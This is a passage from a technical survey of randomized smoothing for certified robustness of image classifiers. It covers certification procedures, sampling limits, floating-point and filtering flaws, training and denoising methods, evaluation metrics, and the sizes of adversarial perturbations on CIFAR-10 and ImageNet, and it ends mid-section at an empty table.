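Suppose that f labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies A, with σ = 0.5. If the true share of A were 98.9%, a count this high would occur only about once in a thousand such samples. The lower bound at α = 0.001 is therefore 98.9%, which gives an R of about 1.14. A share known to be exactly 99% would give 1.16, so the sampling uncertainty lowers R only slightly.

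Steps 1 and 2 need separate samples. If the same votes both chose the class and measured its share, that share would tend to overestimate the class's true probability. If two classes were exactly tied, either could lead by chance, which could double the probability of a false certificate. With separate samples, a wrongly guessed class from step 1 nearly always fails to reach one half in step 3, and CERTIFY abstains.

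CERTIFY sets p_B to 1 − p_A instead of estimating it separately. This is safe because no other class can have more than all the remaining votes. However, a class without a majority never gets a certificate, even where the general formula would give it one. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up, in which case this choice of p_B reduces the radius only slightly.

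### A ceiling on the radius

If f labels every point in space A, the true radius of g is infinite. No finite sample can establish this, because a small region of another class might have escaped all the noisy copies. A class with true share p wins all n votes with probability p^n. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound is therefore the p for which p^n = α, and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

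R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the ceiling is 3.81σ. The table shows how the radius depends on the number of votes at σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies n | R if 99% of votes agree | R if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.14 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.16 | 2.17 |

When the vote is 99% to 1%, extra samples soon stop increasing the certified radius. They add more when the vote is unanimous, but each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before, and certifying a radius of 4σ at α = 0.001 takes about 218,000 unanimous votes. Demanding more confidence reduces the radius only slightly. With σ = 0.5, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify from 1.91 to 1.82.

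With these settings, the certified accuracy of every smoothed classifier drops to zero at 3.81σ, however robust the classifier is. (The summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper credits an ImageNet result at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. The ceiling of 1.91 makes that impossible, and their detailed results show that it belongs to σ = 1.0.)

### What α covers

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and a radius within which g always returns that class. The class may still be wrong for the image, and a wrong class predicted with high confidence also gets a large radius.

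The limit α on the probability of a false certificate applies to each image separately, so α = 0.001 allows an average of up to ten false certificates over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects measured certified accuracy for these errors. If the correction may fail with probability 0.001, a measured 43% on 10,000 images gives a lower bound of 42.8%, and 49% on 500 images gives 48.0%. They leave the correction out of their published figures because it is small.

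In practice, the defender often has only the received image, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate still helps because distance is symmetric. If CERTIFY returns a radius R for the received image and the original lies within R of it, g gives both images the same class.

### PREDICT and forced abstention

A user who needs only the predicted class, without a radius, can run PREDICT. It classifies n noisy copies of x and compares the counts of the two most frequent classes. If a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven with probability at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

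Fewer copies make a narrow win harder to tell from a tie. The table shows the share of votes the test requires for a win in a two-class vote at α = 0.001, alongside Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results at σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies n | Share needed to avoid abstaining | Abstentions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 12% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 4% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 1% | 69% |

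A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000. Most of the extra abstentions at n = 100 were on images that g misclassifies anyway, so accuracy was only four percentage points lower.

These are abstention rates on ordinary images, and an attacker can raise them without leaving the certified ball. The theorem guarantees that A remains the most likely class inside the ball, but its margin may be tiny near the edge. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.641, and a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce A's share to 61%. The ideal classifier g still returns A, but PREDICT with 100 copies needs 67 votes and abstains about 87% of the time. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer, but it may still cause problems for a system that can't act without an answer.

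PREDICT answers more often within the certified radius if it uses more copies or if the certificate is stricter. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying the distance within which A keeps a definite lead. If A must keep 60% of the votes, the radius in this example shrinks from 0.641 to 0.514, and within that smaller radius PREDICT answers at least 99.9% of the time with 1,000 copies.

### Cheaper certificates

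In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that rate, certifying the CIFAR-10 test set would take 42 hours, and certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, of which they certified 500, would take 64 days.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to take fewer samples and accept a smaller radius, which keeps the guarantee valid. Lin and colleagues list refinements of this idea, including methods that take only as many samples as each image needs or compute a tighter bound from the same votes. Two proposals from 2026 reduce computation much further, but each changes what the certificate means.

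Laplace-bridged smoothing, from Lin and colleagues, runs the network f once on x instead of on noisy copies of x. It treats all layers but the last as linear around x, so Gaussian noise in the input becomes roughly Gaussian noise in the logits. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. The procedure samples from the Dirichlet, counts how often A has the highest probability, and applies a Clopper-Pearson bound to the count. Drawing these samples takes almost no compute compared with a pass through the network. Lin and colleagues report speedups of nearly ten times in their main experiments and up to 494 times on two small devices, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4.

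They also offer a theoretical justification for the certificate, but the theorem needs a bound on the votes that f would really cast. Their confidence bound covers only the randomness of the Dirichlet samples, not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the real votes. The linear approximation is reasonable for small noise, but the noisy copies lie far from the original image. Lin and colleagues measured 8.4% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise and smoothed by real voting at σ = 0.5, so any method that certifies far more images for the same network and noise level must be measuring something other than the vote.

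In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explicitly allow their proxy certificate to make some errors. The certificate is a rule that takes little compute, such as approving an input when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They calibrate the threshold on unlabelled images so that false approvals stay below a chosen rate, here 5%. A false approval is an input that the rule approves although a perturbation has changed its prediction.

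Smoothing makes the calibration hold under attack because the probability of a false approval, averaged over Gaussian noise, can change no faster than any other vote share. In the version that uses one noisy copy per calibration image, with σ = 0.5 and a perturbation length of 0.14, it is therefore enough to keep the false approval rate below 2.7% on clean images.

| Method (ImageNet, radius 0.14) | Images certified | Network passes per image |
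|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, with ordinary smoothing when it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

Fifty of the 51 passes go into choosing the class by vote, and the certificate itself takes one.

The 5% limit is an average over future images, so it may not hold for a particular image, class or group. It also depends on the clean images coming from the same source as the calibration set. An attacker could choose starting images on which the proxy fails. CERTIFY's 0.1% limit applies to every image, including one an attacker picks. The proxy is therefore better suited to systems that need a low overall failure rate than to those that must withstand an attacker on each input.

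### Counting only some of the votes

An implementation can also lose the guarantee by accident if it discards some noisy copies, typically those on which the network is unsure, and counts votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines such systems. If a system discards 90% of the copies and labels 90% of the rest A, it reports p_A = 0.9. But only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labelled A, and the proof applies to that 9%. The Neyman-Pearson argument does not bound the share of A among the kept copies, because the fraction of copies kept also changes as the input moves.

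Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if it falls below −1, where f returns class 0, or above 1, where f returns class 1. Of all the noisy copies of x = −0.1, the filter keeps 18.4% with label 0 and 13.6% with label 1, so class 0 has 57.6% of the kept copies. Putting that share into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, which is too large because, by symmetry, the prediction changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away. Using the shares of all the copies instead gives the correct radius, (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136))/2 = 0.1.

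Khilji and colleagues prove that the filtered shares alone cannot guarantee any positive radius, because for any such share some filter puts the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input. They also tested a CIFAR-10 model released with AuditVotes, a published system whose filter keeps copies with a softmax probability above 0.9. At radius 0.5, AuditVotes' counting method certifies 60.1% of the test images, while a valid calculation for the same predictions certifies 32.0%. In a selected group of 128 images, they found 12 for which a perturbation shorter than the claimed radius changed the answer. One such case is enough to refute the certificate, but because the images were selected, 12 in 128 is not an estimate of how often it fails.

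The fix is to keep the discarded copies in the total and use the shares of all the copies in the general formula. This changes no predictions and needs no extra runs of the network. Khilji and colleagues also prove that the filtered shares are safe if the kept region is convex, but a confidence filter doesn't ensure that it is. The AuditVotes filter wasn't worth using anyway, since ordinary smoothing without it certifies 39.2% of the images.

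### Rounding errors

The proofs treat pixel values and noise as real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that rounding alone can make a certified radius too large. They attacked linear classifiers, whose exact radius is known, and a neural network certified by a verification program. Their search for a class change just inside the computed radius succeeded on more than half of the random linear classifiers and on up to 15% of the images they tried against an MNIST network. These rates count an attack as successful if its length, also computed with rounding, is within the radius. Under exact accounting, the rates were lower but still above zero.

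Subtracting a small safety margin from R does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error grows with the number of features and operations. Jin and colleagues could still break some certificates after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds at each step and always rounds them outwards, so the true value stays between them.

Smoothing has a further weakness because rounding can leave a trace of the original pixel in the noisy one, as Voráček and Hein (2022) discovered in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding noise of −0.812 to a pixel of 0.824 gives 0.012. Adding noise of 0.0123 to a black pixel gives 0.0123, and no three-digit noise value could have produced it from 0.824. A classifier can detect this difference by subtracting 0.824 from the noisy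 pixel and adding it back, which leaves 0.012 unchanged but turns 0.0123 into 0.012.

Voráček and Hein built a classifier from this check, using ordinary 64-bit numbers and σ = 0.5. At a pixel value of 210/255, all 100,000 noisy copies passed, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.9. At a pixel value of 0, only 0.82 away, 46% passed and the classifier's answer changed. Applying the check to every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image produced a certified radius of 3.81 at σ = 1, but raising 512 random coordinates by one grey level, a perturbation of length 0.09, reduced the share of noisy copies assigned to the class from nearly 100% to at most 20%.

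The guarantee depends on the overlap between the noise distributions around two images, and floating-point rounding can remove almost all of that overlap. After rounding, a noisy value from one image may have a 1% chance of being a value that adding noise to the other cannot produce. Across 1,536 coordinates, half of a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that the other image could produce every value is then 0.99^1536, or about two in ten million. A classifier that uses the last digits can therefore distinguish the two distributions almost perfectly.

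No ordinary network is known to do this, but standard layers are enough to build one that does. Voráček and Hein warn that a dishonest company could use such a network to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance, much as car makers cheated on emissions tests by detecting them.

They fix the errors by rounding each noisy pixel to a whole grey level before passing it to f. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. They calculate the probability of each rounded value to high precision and draw the values directly using random 64-bit integers, because adding noise and then rounding would bring back the errors. The repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6 for the single-pixel example. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

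The repair added less than 1% to the running time when Voráček and Hein drew one set of noise and used it for every image. Drawing new noise for each image took 32 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 10. The limit α still holds for each image when the noise is reused, but the errors on different images are no longer independent, and Cohen and colleagues' correction for a whole test set requires independence.

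### The quality of the random numbers

CERTIFY also relies on the noise being independent draws from N(0, σ²I). Software usually generates this noise with a seeded deterministic program, then converts the output into normally distributed numbers through further floating-point operations. Voráček and Hein present no false certificate that exploits this conversion, but they consider it a possible loophole because Mironov used a similar flaw in 2012 to break differential privacy guarantees.

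A faulty noise generator can inflate the radius. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 but the defender uses σ = 0.5 in the formula, the radius for a linear classifier comes out 25% too large. Predictable noise is also a risk, because an attacker who knows the 100,000 noise vectors in advance can search for an input whose noisy copies happen to receive the same label. The count is then no longer a reliable basis for estimating p_A. Reused noise carries the same risk whenever an attacker can learn it before choosing an input.

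A cryptographic generator with a secret seed makes the noise unpredictable, provided that new noise is drawn after the input arrives. Voráček and Hein's sampler removes the conversion errors and needs only fair coin tosses, but it can't detect an unfair coin.

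## How large the certified regions are in practice

Running CERTIFY on a test set produces a list of radii, which researchers usually plot as a curve of certified accuracy against radius. The curve starts at the clean accuracy of g and never rises as the radius grows.

### Reading the curve

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs at three noise levels. For each level they trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on images with the same amount of noise. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

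| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

At σ = 0.5, g classifies 57% of the photographs correctly, and 46% are both classified correctly and have a radius of at least 0.5. About half of the correctly classified photographs have a radius of 1.5 or more. No photograph has a radius above 1.91, the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ.

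Each entry is also a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If an attacker's perturbations are all shorter than 0.5, the classifier with σ = 0.25 still gets at least 49% of these photographs right, apart from the rare false certificates that α allows.

A larger σ makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers certified accuracy at small radii. Certifying a radius of 1.0 takes 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.5 but only 84% at σ = 1.0. Even so, the share of images certified at that radius falls from 37% at σ = 0.5 to 33% at σ = 1.0, because the stronger noise obscures more of each image.

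Papers often report certified accuracy only for the best σ at each radius. A classifier with 67% clean accuracy does best at radius 0.5, one with 57% at radius 1.0, and one with 44% at radii 2.0 and 3.0. A defender who wants the 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.0 has to accept 38% instead of 49% at radius 0.5. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found that the σ giving the largest radius varies widely from image to image, which is why some methods choose σ separately for each input.

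These were strong results for 2019. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the best deterministic method they tested, from Wong and colleagues, on a dataset small enough for both. With the same small network, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and with a 110-layer network it did so at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attribute the gap to the deterministic method's training, which constrains the network so heavily that many of its weights become zero.

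### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

The radius formula is the best possible for given vote shares, so later improvements in isotropic smoothing have come mainly from base classifiers with larger majorities under noise. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, used Gaussian augmentation to train CIFAR-10 networks, with four noisy copies of each image per training step. At σ = 0.25 they certified 50.0% of the test images at radius 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues (2019) certified 42% at the same σ. Part of the progress that later papers report over the 2019 figures may come from more thorough training on ordinary Gaussian noise.

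Salman and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has just altered. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead of f:

1. Draw a few noise vectors for a training image (between one and eight on CIFAR-10, one on ImageNet).
2. Use gradient steps to find a perturbation, no longer than a chosen limit, that lowers the correct class's average softmax probability over the noisy copies.
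3. Add the same noise vectors to the perturbed image and train f on the results with the correct label.

In the second step, SmoothAdv averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm to get the loss. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the losses of the individual noisy copies instead, and that attack worked poorly, probably because the average loss can grow without any votes changing. Lowering the correct class's probability on one copy from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to that copy's loss, although f was almost certainly misclassifying the copy already. The same change hardly affects the average probability, so the SmoothAdv attack depends mostly on copies whose votes can still change. Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of f, without the average over noise, led to noticeably smaller certified radii.

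SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Clean accuracy sometimes fell slightly. Raising the limit on the training perturbation is a second way to trade certified accuracy at small radii for certified accuracy at large ones.

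More data helped mostly at small radii. When Salman and colleagues pretrained the CIFAR-10 networks on ImageNet or added unlabelled images, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 73% to about 80%. At radius 1.0, the best of these variants reached 40%, up from 38%.

### Training for consistency and confidence

SmoothAdv takes a lot of computation because it runs an attack on every training image. MACER (Zhai et al., 2020) needs no attack. It replaces the votes in the radius formula with average softmax probabilities, which makes the radius differentiable, and trains f to increase it. Jeong and Shin (2020) proposed consistency training, which penalises f for giving different predictions on different noisy copies of the same image.

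Two later methods from Jeong and colleagues control how confident the smoothed classifier becomes. SmoothMix (2021) trains on blends of an image and an adversarial version of it, with labels that become less certain as the blend nears the adversarial version. If f already classifies nearly all noisy copies of an image correctly, CAT-RS (2023) trains on especially damaging noise. If f misclassifies many of the copies, CAT-RS leaves out some of the hardest ones.

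The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, using the best available σ for each radius. The figures come from Sun and colleagues, who used published networks where they could and retrained the rest. The exception is MACER on ImageNet, for which the table gives the figures its designers reported.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 2.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
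|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 50.0 | 23.8 | 6.0 | 49.4 | 37.2 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 57.0 | 33.7 | 18.4 | 55.5 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 19.7 |
| MACER | 55.9 | 34.0 | 18.6 | 57.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Consistency | 57.5 | 35.9 | 16.6 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 24.2 | 17.4 |
| SmoothMix | 56.8 | 37.6 | 18.6 | 50.0 | 43.4 | 26.2 | 20.4 |
| CAT-RS | 58.8 | 38.5 | 19.3 | – | – | 26.8 | 20.2 |

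All five methods improve on plain Gaussian noise, especially at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0, they certify roughly three times as many images. The differences among the five are much smaller. Consistency and SmoothMix look weak on ImageNet at radius 0.5 partly because Sun and colleagues list no σ = 0.25 networks for them. For CAT-RS on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues list results only at σ = 1.0.

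### Removing the noise before classifying

A defender can also denoise the input instead of retraining the classifier. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds the noise as usual, passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, and gives the result to a classifier trained without noise. The theorem makes no assumptions about f, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f. Early certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at radius 0.5 because the denoisers weren't good enough.

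Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. During training, the model sees mixtures of the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

and learns to recover x, with values of α that range from almost no noise to almost nothing else. Dividing the mixture by √α leaves x plus noise with variance (1 − α)/α. To use the model for smoothing, the defender therefore chooses the α for which

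σ² = (1 − α)/α

and multiplies each noisy copy by √α before passing it to the model. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.25 on the usual scale becomes 0.5, and α is 0.8.

A diffusion model normally takes hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues run it once and keep its first estimate of the clean image. That saves a great deal of computation and also gives better accuracy. The single-step images are blurry but mostly faithful, whereas the full process fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. (A more advanced sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than a single step. At σ = 1.0 it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model for every noisy copy.)

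Training on many noise levels also seems to make diffusion models better denoisers. Carlini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range. At σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of the images denoised by the first model and 72.3% of those denoised by the second.

On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of the test images at radius 0.5 with a clean accuracy of 82.8%, both far above earlier results. It certified 54.3% at radius 1.0 and 29.5% at radius 2.0, but only 13.1% at radius 3.0. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, DRT, a 2021 method that combines several networks, certifies slightly more at radii 1.5 and 2.0 and reaches 23.4% at radius 3.0, although they write that the new method outperforms every earlier one up to radius 2.0.

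They suspect that the method weakens at large radii because the diffusion model invents content when the noise is very strong. Using fewer samples probably contributes too, since they took 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image and Cohen and colleagues took 100,000. With α = 0.001 and σ = 1.0, a radius of 3.0 can be certified from 10,000 copies only if at most 3 votes (0.03%) go to other classes. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 0.1%.

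The classifier's training data explains only part of the gain. Carlini and colleagues used large classifiers that had learned from extra images, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. It certified 55.7% of the images at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% for the larger classifier. After further training on denoised CIFAR-10 images, it reached 63.8%.

The main disadvantage is the amount of computation. The CIFAR-10 version processes 825 noisy copies per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so 100,000 copies of one image take about two minutes and the full test set takes two weeks. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) avoids the denoiser by adding a small number of trainable weights to a large classifier and training only those on noisy images. Its headline results, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet, do not include a radius. A similar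 CIFAR-10 classifier scores 97.9% on clean images, so the 98% probably applies to very weak noise and a very small radius.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on isotropic smoothing mostly refines diffusion denoising or how f is trained. *DiffSmooth* (2023) combined the two by putting a diffusion model in front of a network trained for smoothing. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the difference between denoised images and the clean images classifiers learn from. It trains the classifier on deliberately difficult versions of the denoiser's errors, and reports gains on CIFAR-10 of 2.7 percentage points at radius 0.75 and 3.8 at radius 1.0.

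The table compares the 2019 figures with two later sets of results, again using the best σ for each radius. The row for Sun and colleagues gives results for their own training method, which they presented at a 2025 conference. The CIFAR-10 entries for Carlini and colleagues come from a classifier with further training on denoised images.

| Results | Extra data | Noisy copies per ImageNet image | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
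|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | no | 100,000 | 43 | 22 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues | yes | 10,000 | 65.5 | 35.5 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | no | 100,000 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 55.8 | 43.8 | 27.0 | 19.4 |

On ImageNet, all three groups got their best result with σ = 0.25 at radius 0.5, σ = 0.5 at radius 1.0, and σ = 1.0 at the larger radii. Diffusion denoising works better at small radii, and specialised training works better at the largest ones.

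Small differences on ImageNet mean little, because few groups certify the whole test set. Cohen and colleagues used 500 images, so their 49% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues used a different sample of 1,000, so their 71.1% has a margin of about 3 points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests stronger noise (σ from 1.0 to 2.0) on only 250 images, and its margin can exceed 6 points.

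In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) add randomness inside the network and limit how quickly its outputs can change, so their results are harder to compare with those of purely isotropic smoothing. At σ = 0.25 they report 36.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, which is beyond the 0.95 that 100,000 votes can certify. They also derive a certificate from the gap between the two highest logits, and that limit doesn't necessarily apply to it.

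The comparison with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet seems to contain an error. For σ = 0.5 it lists 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7% at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, almost exactly what Cohen and colleagues reported at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. This makes ordinary smoothing look much weaker than it is. Even if the reported figures are correct, the new method's 55.6% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 is well below the 71.1% from diffusion denoising.

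### Average certified radius and easy images

Many papers summarize the certified accuracy curve with the average certified radius, which equals the area under the curve. It is the mean certified radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it because it rewards a classifier for doing even better on easy images and for ignoring hard ones.

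They illustrate this with a dataset that has two equally common classes. One classifier returns the same class for every input, so its vote is always unanimous and it is right on half of the images. Another gives 90% of the votes to the correct class on every image, so its smoothed version is always right. The table shows their average certified radii at σ = 1, with a final row for the usual 100,000 votes.

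| Noisy copies n | Always the same class | 90% of votes correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The useless classifier ranks first by a wide margin at the usual setting, and the ranking changes twice as n grows from 50 to 200. This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius by 0.76σ, about as much as raising it from 50% to 78%, while raising it from 0 to 50% adds nothing.

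Sun and colleagues checked whether real training methods had the same bias. On CIFAR-10, the specialised methods produced more images with vote shares close to 0 and more with shares close to 1 than plain Gaussian training. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 51.5% with Gaussian training and between 39.5% and 45.7% with the other five methods. The gradients that update the network's weights showed a similar shift. The average gradient from an easy image was 0.45 times as large as that from a hard one in Gaussian training, but 4.28 times as large in CAT-RS.

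To confirm the explanation, they made three changes to Gaussian training to favour easy images. After an initial period, they discarded training images with low vote shares, then repeated images with large radii more often, and replaced ordinary noise with the nearest noise vector of the same length that fooled f. The resulting networks had the highest average certified radius at every σ tested on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the same changes achieved 85% to 97% of the best methods' gains over Gaussian training.

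Favouring easy images doesn't always reduce accuracy much, though. At σ = 0.25, discarding the hard training images on its own lowered clean accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.2%, and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. Sun and colleagues also accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

In a survey of 13 papers at major conferences, ten proposed a modified base model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius alone, without an improvement at every radius.

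Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids extreme weights, because each image counts once or not at all. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all σ at each radius, for a fixed number of noisy copies. They also recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares, which readers can use to work out the results for other sample sizes.

### Shrinking regions and uneven classes

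Certified accuracy is an average, so it can hide large differences between classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) links these differences to the shrinking of class regions described earlier. As σ increases, a bounded or cone-shaped region eventually disappears from g, and narrower cones disappear at lower σ.

Suppose f assigns class A to a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, and class B to everything else. At σ = 0.12 the noise vector is about 6.7 long, so nearly all noisy copies of the centre stay inside the ball and g returns A there. At σ = 0.25 it is about 13.9 long, so nearly all copies fall outside and g returns B everywhere. Real class regions must extend much further than this in most directions, since networks trained on noise still work at σ = 0.25, but the regions of some classes extend less far than others.

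The effect also limits how far a defender can usefully raise σ. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, the average certified radius grew with σ until σ was between 0.5 and 1.0, then declined. Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with Gaussian training follow the same pattern, with averages of 0.486, 0.562 and 0.534 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. With the specialised training methods, the average keeps rising up to σ = 1.0, so better training can shift the decline to a larger σ.

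As a class's region shrinks, g assigns some of its images to neighbouring classes, whose accuracy may improve. An overall accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 could mean that g gets half of every class right, or that it gets 90% right in five classes and 10% in the other five. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that has a high average certified radius but never learns to recognise certain faces. Reporting certified accuracy for each class, or for each person in that example, would reveal the problem.

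## Whether the certified regions contain the attacks' perturbations

A certificate of radius R guarantees that no perturbation with l_2 length below R changes the prediction. It therefore covers an attack only if the attack's perturbations are shorter than R. On CIFAR-10, the shortest perturbations are about a tenth as long as those FGSM produces at its usual setting, so a radius that covers one attack may not cover another.

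### Attacks that look for the shortest perturbation

Carlini and Wagner's l_2 attack succeeded on all 1,000 images they tested from each dataset. The table gives the average length of the attack's perturbations, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Target class | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong class | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Random wrong class | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
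| Hardest wrong class | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |

The ImageNet experiment covered only 100 of the 999 wrong classes, so the true extremes lie a little further apart. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and an image it already misclassifies needs no perturbation to reach a wrong class. If the 0.17 average counts those images as zeros, the average over the rest is about 0.21.

These lengths are very small. Changing 1,900 of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level each gives a length of 0.17. On ImageNet, a length of 0.32 allows a change of one grey level in about 6,700 coordinates, or 2.5% of the image. (This network takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. The same change in every coordinate is 1.33 times as long there as at 224 by 224, the size that most certified classifiers use.)

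For DeepFool and L-BFGS, the main measurements are relative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image, then averaged over the test set. DeepFool's average was 0.023 and 0.030 on two CIFAR-10 networks, 0.0027 on CaffeNet and 0.0019 on GoogLeNet, two ImageNet networks. The L-BFGS figures were 0.024 and 0.039 on the CIFAR-10 networks, with none for ImageNet. (The paper describes the ImageNet perturbations as 1,000 times smaller than the image, but 0.0019 is closer to one part in 500.)

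Turning these ratios into lengths requires an assumption about the images. If the networks received raw pixels with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, an image has length 0.5√d, which is 27.7 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet. The estimates are then:

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.52 | – |
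| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.37 | – |

Many networks of that period subtracted the average image from each input. If the ratios refer to images prepared that way, the lengths are roughly half as large. The CIFAR-10 estimates still look about right, because Carlini and Wagner measured 0.85 with DeepFool on their own network. On ImageNet they measured 0.91, well above the estimates, with a different network and larger images.

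On the same networks, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were a fifth as long as DeepFool's on CIFAR-10, about a third as long on ImageNet and two thirds as long on MNIST. DeepFool's lengths therefore overestimate the distance from an image to the nearest error. The Carlini-Wagner lengths are also only upper bounds on that distance, so they may overestimate it too.

### FGSM and other attacks limited in l_∞

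FGSM moves every coordinate by ε, so its perturbation has length ε√d. The dimension matters a great deal:

| Dataset | ε | l_2 length |
|---|---|---|
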